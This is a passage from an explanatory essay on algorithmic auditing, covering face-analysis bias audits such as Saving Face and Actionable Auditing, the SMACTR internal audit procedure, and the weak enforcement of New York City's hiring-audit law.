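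Publishing a test also shows companies what to improve. In *Saving Face*, Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020) studied this problem using a second face set, CelebSET, which contains 20 photographs each of 80 celebrities, divided equally among the same four groups. In October 2019 they ran it on products from Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai. A follow-up to *Gender Shades* had already audited Amazon, but no audit in the series had covered Clarifai. They tested five tasks, and the table shows the gap in accuracy, in percentage points, between the best and worst of the four groups.

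| Task | Microsoft | Amazon | Clarifai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing gender | 0.25 | 0.50 | 19.10 |
| Estimating age | 29.47 | 29.10 | 11.21 |
| Naming the celebrity | 3.90 | 6.71 | 10.50 |
| Detecting a smile | 8.02 | 9.75 | 3.00 |
| Finding the face in a picture | 4.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Earlier audits had drawn public attention to errors in gender classification. On that task, Microsoft's accuracy gap between groups was equal to one photograph out of the 400 in each group, and Amazon's was equal to two. Clarifai's gap was about as large as Microsoft's had been in 2017. On age, which the earlier audits had not covered, Microsoft and Amazon had gaps of nearly 30 points. Raji and colleagues concluded that outside audits may push companies to fix only the tasks that auditors test in public.

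The gender row supports this fairly well. The age row is weaker evidence, because nobody had measured the same gaps before the audits and because age is harder to estimate. Amazon got it right only 58% of the time overall, even with an eight-year margin. Ages in CelebSET also differed between groups. Lighter-skinned women averaged 32 and darker-skinned men 41, so a product that was less accurate on older faces would appear less accurate on certain groups. Amazon also already found faces almost equally well across groups, though earlier audits of its product had not targeted that task. The audits probably directed the companies' efforts, but CelebSET can't show how much.

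The paper's other objection to a narrow test is that it can make a dubious task look respectable. Software that sorts faces into two genders excludes non-binary people even when it runs as designed and its error rates are equal across groups. Uber had already locked transgender drivers out of their accounts because its face software failed to recognise them.

An audit itself intrudes on people's privacy. To test a product on a group, an auditor needs photographs of that group, and if the group is rare in the source collection, each member is more likely to end up in the test. A picture of a Black celebrity was twice as likely to enter CelebSET as a picture of a white one. None of the celebrities had agreed to this, and the researchers had no practical way of asking them. IBM had also built its Diversity in Faces collection from Flickr photographs without the consent of the people in them.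 Companies have gone further in the name of better representation, and one startup made a deal with Zimbabwe's government for the faces of millions of citizens. The parliament portraits avoided the worst of these problems, but the politicians hadn't volunteered as test subjects either.

Readers can check an audit only if the auditors publish their photographs, but the company can then train its product on the same pictures and pass the next test without improving for anyone else. Naming companies can also lead them to restrict access. For example, the face-analysis company Kairos put its product behind an expensive paywall after an audit, which made a repeat test harder while business customers could still use it.

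*Saving Face* was partly a warning to lawmakers. Some American proposals at the time treated passing *Gender Shades* and NIST's tests as a way for a product to win approval or escape a moratorium. Raji and colleagues thought this misunderstood the purpose of an audit, whose "humble goal" is to "expose blind spots rather than validate performance". A bad result can justify stopping a product, but passing shows only that it performed well for the groups and tasks tested.

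They also argued that auditors should look at how a company builds its product. For example, they examined the lists of celebrities that two of the products could name. Among the people whose ethnicity they could identify, about 74% on Clarifai's list and 37% on Microsoft's were white. Auditors could not have learned this from the accuracy scores on CelebSET, because someone had decided who counted as a celebrity before the software processed any faces.

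### An audit from inside the company

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) sets out a first-party procedure for examining those earlier decisions before launch. The procedure is called SMACTR, after its five stages of scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. The paper illustrates it with an imaginary consultancy that has two clients, one who wants software to screen reports of child abuse and another who wants a photo booth that takes the picture when the customer smiles.

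In the scoping stage, the auditors establish what the product is for and which principles it should satisfy. The product team gives them the product's requirements and a statement of those principles. The auditors write an ethical review and a social impact assessment, which describes whom the product might harm and how badly.

In the mapping stage, the auditors identify who made each decision. They interview engineers and managers, draw up a map of everyone involved and review the records of earlier versions. They also begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a method from aerospace and other safety engineering that lists the ways a design could foreseeably fail and the consequences of each failure. For the child-abuse tool, a false alarm may separate a family that could have recovered, and a missed case may leave a child injured or dead. The photo booth may cause milder harm by not working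 for autistic customers or for people whose culture treats smiling differently.

In artifact collection, the auditors draw up a checklist of the documents that should exist and gather them. Two of the main ones are the model card, which describes how a model works, what it is for and how well it does on different groups, and the datasheet, which records where the data came from. If these are missing, the auditors may be able to make the product team write them, or may write them themselves. The work is slow, and the paper calls the whole process "necessarily boring".

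In the testing stage, the auditors try to make the system fail in the ways they have listed. They might feed the smile detector pictures chosen to cause errors, or run invented family profiles through the child-abuse tool to see whether it associates risk with race or poverty. They then rank each risk as high, middle or low on a chart that combines the failure's likelihood and severity. They estimate likelihood partly from the tests, and severity from the impact assessment and interviews.

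In the reflection stage, the auditors compare the results with the principles from the scoping stage and agree with the engineers on a plan for reducing the risks. The auditors also assemble a design history file, an idea from the medical device industry that lets a later reader reconstruct the main decisions, and summarise it in a final report. In the example, the photo booth can go ahead after the team retrains the model on more varied faces and asks customers for permission, while the child-abuse project may stall or end.

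An audit like this could have answered the question that *Gender Shades* left open, because the auditors would have had the training data. It could also have found the problem before anyone bought the product. But the paper gives little evidence that the procedure works. Both clients are fictional, and only the photo booth gets a complete worked example, so the paper doesn't show how well the procedure works under a real deadline. The procedure also starts after the company has decided to audit a product, so it doesn't cover how to choose which products to audit.

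The procedure also does not specify what result is good enough. Raji and colleagues imagine an engineering team asking how close to equal the error rates must be. They reply that safety engineers define a tolerable level of risk and that ethics could develop something similar. Until it does, the auditors and the product team, who both work for the company that wants to sell the product, have to negotiate the threshold case by case.

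The paper doesn't give auditors a veto over the launch, so a company's leadership can read a damning report and launch the product anyway. According to the paper, an audit can still "inform the ultimate decision to abandon" a system, and the auditors review the plan for fixing it with the leadership. The auditors can also refuse to begin their review until the documents are complete, which may cause a delay.

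## Consequences: when an audit changes something

Buolamwini and Gebru warned Microsoft, IBM and Face++ before publishing *Gender Shades*. On 19 December 2017 they sent the companies a version of the paper that did not name them, and on 9 February 2018 the *New York Times* reported the results and named the companies. The procedure comes from computer security, where a researcher who finds a flaw tells the product's maker privately, allows time for a repair and then tells the public. In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) examined what the companies did next.

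### The retest

On 21 August 2018 Raji and Buolamwini ran the same parliamentary portraits through the latest versions of the three products tested in *Gender Shades*. They added products from Amazon and Kairos.

| Product | Named in *Gender Shades* | Error rate for darker-skinned women, May 2017 | The same, August 2018 | Gap between best and worst group, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 1.5 points |
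| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 3.6 points |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 16.7 points |
| Kairos | No | Unknown | 22.5% | 22.5 points |
| Amazon | No | Unknown | 31.4% | 31.4 points |

At the three named companies, the error rate for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Overall error also fell, by 5.7 to 8.3 points, so the companies narrowed the gap without losing overall accuracy.

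IBM reported an error rate of about 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its own reconstruction of the test, much lower than the audit's figure. IBM counted only the answers its software gave with more than 99% confidence, while the audit counted every answer. The companies did not have the auditors' photographs at this stage, but the paper explained how to assemble a similar set, so a company could have tuned its product to similar faces. Raji and Buolamwini accept that a product might do well on the audit's portraits and worse on other faces.

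### Whether naming caused the improvement

Raji and Buolamwini conclude that the audit did much more for the products it targeted than for the others. Amazon and Kairos can't establish this on their own, because nobody had run either product on the portraits in 2017. An estimate of the effect would need a figure for both sides of this subtraction:

effect of naming = (fall in error at named companies) − (fall in error at unnamed companies)

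The second term is unknown, as Raji and Buolamwini acknowledge. If face-analysis software was improving everywhere, Amazon and Kairos may have improved as well.

An equal improvement across the industry looks unlikely, at least in Amazon's case. IBM's fall of 17.7 points was the smallest of the three. For Amazon to have improved by as much, its error rate for darker-skinned women would have had to be about 49% in 2017, roughly the same as guessing at random. Kairos would have had to start at about 40%, which is bad but possible. But companies improve at different speeds for reasons unrelated to audits, and two comparison companies are too few to rule out that explanation.

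Better evidence is that IBM and Microsoft both cited *Gender Shades* when they released their updates. Amazon also provides something close to a second test, since Raji and Buolamwini named it in January 2019. By that October, its gap in gender classification had almost vanished on the celebrity photographs in *Saving Face*, where Raji and colleagues note that Amazon had released a new version in response to the audit. Clarifai, which no audit had named, still had a large gap. Amazon's two gaps are not strictly comparable because the earlier audit used photographs of parliamentarians, but the pattern is what one would expect if naming companies leads them to improve their products.

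It is less clear that publicity caused the improvement. Buolamwini presented IBM's improved results alongside the original findings, so IBM must have begun work before publication, either after the private warning or earlier. By the time of the warning, IBM knew that the findings would be published. The study can't separate the effect of the warning from that of the threat of publicity, so an auditor who wants the same result would be wise to use both.

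The improvement also did not spread to the whole industry. *Two-Face* (2021), a later audit of commercial face recognition, reviews several follow-up studies and reports that disparities persisted after the first audit. Fixing gender classification also does not necessarily fix face matching, which is a separate task. In 2019 NIST examined 189 face-matching programs and found that some falsely matched Asian and African American faces up to 100 times as often as white ones.

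### What the companies decided later

The companies' public replies varied. Microsoft set up an internal committee on AI and ethics in March 2018, and IBM published a set of principles in May. The founder of Kairos wrote about having a personal connection to the problem as a minority founder. Amazon, answering a separate audit by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), argued that society would be worse off if it outlawed new technology because some people might abuse it. Face++ seemed the least responsive, although Raji and Buolamwini searched only English-language sources and could have missed statements its Chinese owner made in China.

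The largest decisions came in June 2020. IBM left the face-recognition market, Amazon paused police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to police until Congress passed a law. The widespread protests for racial equity at the time look like the immediate cause, but the audits had contributed earlier. Amazon shareholders who wanted the company to stop selling to police had cited *Gender Shades*, as had Kamala Harris, then a senator, in letters to federal agencies.

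A company that repairs a product is responding to complaints about its error rates, while one that withdraws it is responding to complaints about its use. Raji and Buolamwini warn that face analysis can still be used as a weapon or to invade privacy after the error rates converge. Repair may even make the product more useful for surveillance.

### Which audits lead to change

Unlike most academic audits, *Gender Shades* had effects that others could document. Birhane and colleagues describe the impact of the academic studies they surveyed as "often unclear", and few of those studies include a call for any particular change. They also examined six kinds of audit practice outside universities for comparison, and found the clearest results in the work of journalists, campaign groups and lawyers who act for the people harmed.

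| Auditor | Examples of what followed |
|---|---|
| Journalists | A liver-transplant algorithm that favoured rich, urban patients went out of use; Facebook had to stop using an audience tool for housing advertisements under a Justice Department settlement |
| Campaign groups | The ACLU won an injunction in Idaho against algorithm-driven welfare cuts for people with developmental disabilities |
| Law firms | Foxglove, a nonprofit, helped force the British government to abandon algorithms for grading A-levels and sorting visa applications |
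| Government agencies | Britain's data protection regulator fined TikTok £12.7 million for misusing children's data |
| Corporate audit reports | Companies reformed some practices and promised further changes |
| Consultancies | Effects were mostly unclear; HireVue announced changes after its ORCAA audit, but only once a privacy group had complained to the Federal Trade Commission |

Academic work has had some successes of this kind. After an audit of 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection that researchers used to train vision models, its creators withdrew it. A study of loan apps in India may have contributed to Google's decision to restrict the personal data such apps can collect.

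Birhane and colleagues link an audit's success to specific demands. When the auditor names the target and says what it should do, the audit is harder to ignore and campaigners have something definite to ask for. Critics said ORCAA's audit of HireVue was too general to support such demands. Success also depended on the auditor's relations with the people affected, and on work before and after the measurement, such as finding the harm and organising a response. It seemed to matter less whether the auditor was internal or external, or whether the audit came before or after launch.

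These conclusions are plausible, but the comparison is uneven. Birhane and colleagues compared 341 papers, most of them obscure, with a small number of organisations picked partly for their prominence. For journalism they looked at ProPublica and The Markup, probably the two outlets most likely to have had an effect. The survey doesn't count how many of either outlet's investigations changed nothing, so it can't show that a typical journalistic audit achieves more than a typical academic one. Many of the successes also involved a court or regulator with the power to compel a change, and that power may have contributed more than the audit's design.

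In their survey, Birhane and colleagues also warn that audits cannot address every harm. Surveillance can discourage people from speaking or assembling even if the cameras identify everyone correctly, and a few companies can accumulate power through products that all pass their tests. They think such cases need moral or rights-based arguments, because an auditor measures a system against an expectation, which does not address the objection that the system should not exist.

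### Conditions for audits with force

If outcomes depend on courts and regulators, lawmakers can improve them by changing the rules around audits. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji and colleagues compared 13 audit schemes, ranging from children's products to nursing homes, to find rules that had worked elsewhere.

They suggest a national system to which anyone could report harm from an algorithm. The US Food and Drug Administration already collects reports about drugs and medical devices and uses them to choose products for closer inspection. Complaints can be a good guide. Those about nursing homes, for example, predicted how the homes would do at later inspections. But people in poor and minority neighbourhoods are less likely to complain to a city about the state of their streets, so those running a register of complaints about algorithms would need to seek out people who don't report.

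The best evidence concerns who pays the auditor. In a two-year randomised trial, environmental auditors reported more accurately when their fees came from a common pool than when the firm under audit paid them. Car owners who can choose their emissions testers choose lenient ones. Raji and colleagues therefore prefer that a regulator or accreditation body select AI auditors, or that a central fund pay them. They also propose an oversight board modelled on the one that supervises American financial auditors. It could set standards, discipline auditors and stop them selling other services to the companies they audit.

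Accreditation matters most where the audited company chooses and pays its auditor. All the third-party schemes of that type in their comparison required auditors to have some official recognition. ("Third-party" here has its older meaning, which includes firms hired by the company being audited.) The evidence for making companies change auditors regularly is more mixed, because an auditor who stays learns how the company works but may also become more lenient. In nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers, inspectors were more lenient with factories they had visited before.

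The 13 schemes all give auditors some way to see confidential information. Outsiders who audit AI usually have no such access, and companies have threatened some of them. Instagram made legal threats against the German group AlgorithmWatch, and the face-recognition company Clearview AI subpoenaed civil society groups that monitored it. *Can AI be Auditable?* describes a Dutch case in which outside auditors did get access. From 2012 to 2023, the Dutch student-finance agency used a simple set of rules to decide whose grants to check. After people raised concerns, the agency gave the auditors the data and documents. They found that the rules discriminated, and their audits led to redress for those affected.

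Raji, Costanza-Chock and Buolamwini also argued for credible third-party audits in their 2023 UNESCO chapter, "Change from the Outside". The main uncertainty is how well lessons from other industries transfer to AI. A second inspector can check a pollution reading with the same instrument, but two competent auditors might disagree about whether a hiring tool is fair.

### New York's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 is a test case for requiring audits without most of these conditions. Employers choose and pay the auditor, the city keeps no central collection of reports, and a tool can fail the four-fifths rule without breaking this law, although other discrimination laws still apply. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023.

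For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from only 18 (5%) and the required notices to applicants from 13 (3%).

The other 373 employers didn't necessarily break the law by publishing no audit. The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement, for example because its score outweighs every other criterion. Each employer decides whether that describes its own hiring, so two employers could use the same software and only one would need an audit. Some of the 373 may use no such tool, and others may have sent their notices by email or hidden an audit somewhere the students didn't look. The study calls this situation, in which outsiders can count only the employers that comply, "null compliance". Employers also have a reason not to publish, since the fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day,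 while an audit with bad numbers could help someone bring a much more expensive discrimination claim.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, searched for hundreds of hours and by November 2024 had found 44 reports containing 116 audits, covering about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. The audits that do appear have serious weaknesses. One tested a tool on scores from a random-number generator. Others pooled data from several employers, so an employer could publish an audit that included none of its own applicants.

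Missing information was the most common problem. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex, and the auditors left them out of the calculation. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter. If *x* applicants have no recorded group, and all of them belonged to group *a*, the group's true selection rate would lie between these limits:

selected from *a* ÷ (applicants from *a* + *x*) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected from *a* + *x*) ÷ (applicants from *a* + *x*)

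Suppose a tool passes 50% of men and 45 of 100 women, and 50 more applicants didn't state their sex. The published impact ratio leaves out those 50, so it is 0.45 ÷ 0.50 = 0.90, which satisfies the four-fifths rule. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's rate would be 45 ÷ 150 = 0.30 and the ratio would be 0.60. If all 50 were women and the tool passed them, the ratio would be about 1.27.

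By this method, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8, though Gerchick and colleagues say this worst case is unlikely in practice. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the rest, the share fell to 28%. Even without adjustment, 53% of the audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action.

The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law in December 2025 and called it "ineffective". According to *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, city officials had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same material. Enforcement relied on complaints, but 75% of the staff's test calls to the city's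 hotline never reached the department responsible. The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools.

The record of New York's law does little to recommend mandatory audits, but it is weak evidence against the kind that Raji and colleagues proposed. The law required audits but did not provide for the independent selection of auditors. It also relied on complaints, and New York had no reliable way to receive them.

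### Audit-washing and other objections

Some critics think bad audits do more harm than no audits. In a 2022 paper on AI accountability, Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu examined the danger of audit-washing, the use of a weak or narrow audit to make a system look sound. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), a study of audits of DNA-analysis software, describes such an audit as lending credibility to a system that doesn't work. Clearview AI, for example, advertised perfect accuracy across all demographic groups by what it called the ACLU's method, but this didn't address the lawsuits over how it had obtained images of people's faces. In New York, one vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening was free of "any biases", though the public version of the audit omitted the number of applicants in each group.

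The usual reply is to make audits more open. Gerchick and colleagues want regulators to keep every report in one public place, in a standard format, so that companies can't quietly replace an old one. This would help researchers catch exaggerated claims, but it would do less for a job applicant who sees only that a tool has passed an audit. To protect applicants, a regulator would also have to police the advertising.

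Another objection to mandatory audits is the industry they create. Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024), in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, warn that established audit firms may reduce ambitious methods to standard procedures, or fail to carry them out because of subcontracting and tight deadlines. Early evidence from Europe partly supports this. Srba (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, compared audit reports under the Digital Services Act and found large differences in method and technical depth. These differences seem to reflect a lack of common standards more than an excess of them, but either problem would make audits less dependable for the public. Paying firms from a common fund would weaken their incentive to please clients, but it would not make them better at testing recommendation algorithms.

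AI changes faster than committees can revise standards. In *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2025), David Manheim and colleagues argue that publishing more standards can do harm, and propose a permanent board to keep audit methods up to date. Its job would overlap with that of the oversight board in *Outsider Oversight*, though that board would also discipline auditors. A board that only wrote standards would not have helped New York much, because the city already had rules and failed to notice when employers broke them.

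A more basic objection is that certifying a tool and exposing its faults are different jobs. A hospital that wants to buy a diagnostic tool needs someone with full access to say whether it is good enough. An uninvited outsider can report a fault but can't certify that there are no others. The objection is right about access, as *Outsider Oversight* concedes when it asks for access backed by law. It is less convincing about whether the auditor's verdict can be trusted. One auditor in New York passed tools, including some for which most applicants' demographic data was missing, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published case in which that auditor had failed one. A pass is useful only if the auditor is free to fail the client, and auditors find it harder to pass everyone when outsiders can contradict them.

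In the abstract for her April 2026 talk at MIT (MIT EECS, *EECS Special Seminar*), Raji describes auditing as a way to find out both whether deployed systems meet their objectives and what risks they pose. She wants auditors to supplement benchmarks with incident reports, simulations of how people use a system at work, and pilot experiments. She also wants their findings to be "sufficiently material for downstream legal actions", a stricter standard than *Gender Shades* had to meet. Microsoft and IBM changed their products after a private warning and the threat of bad publicity, and they could fix the fault within months. A company that can ignore the publicity, or would lose money by fixing the fault, may act only when a court or regulator accepts the audit as evidence.
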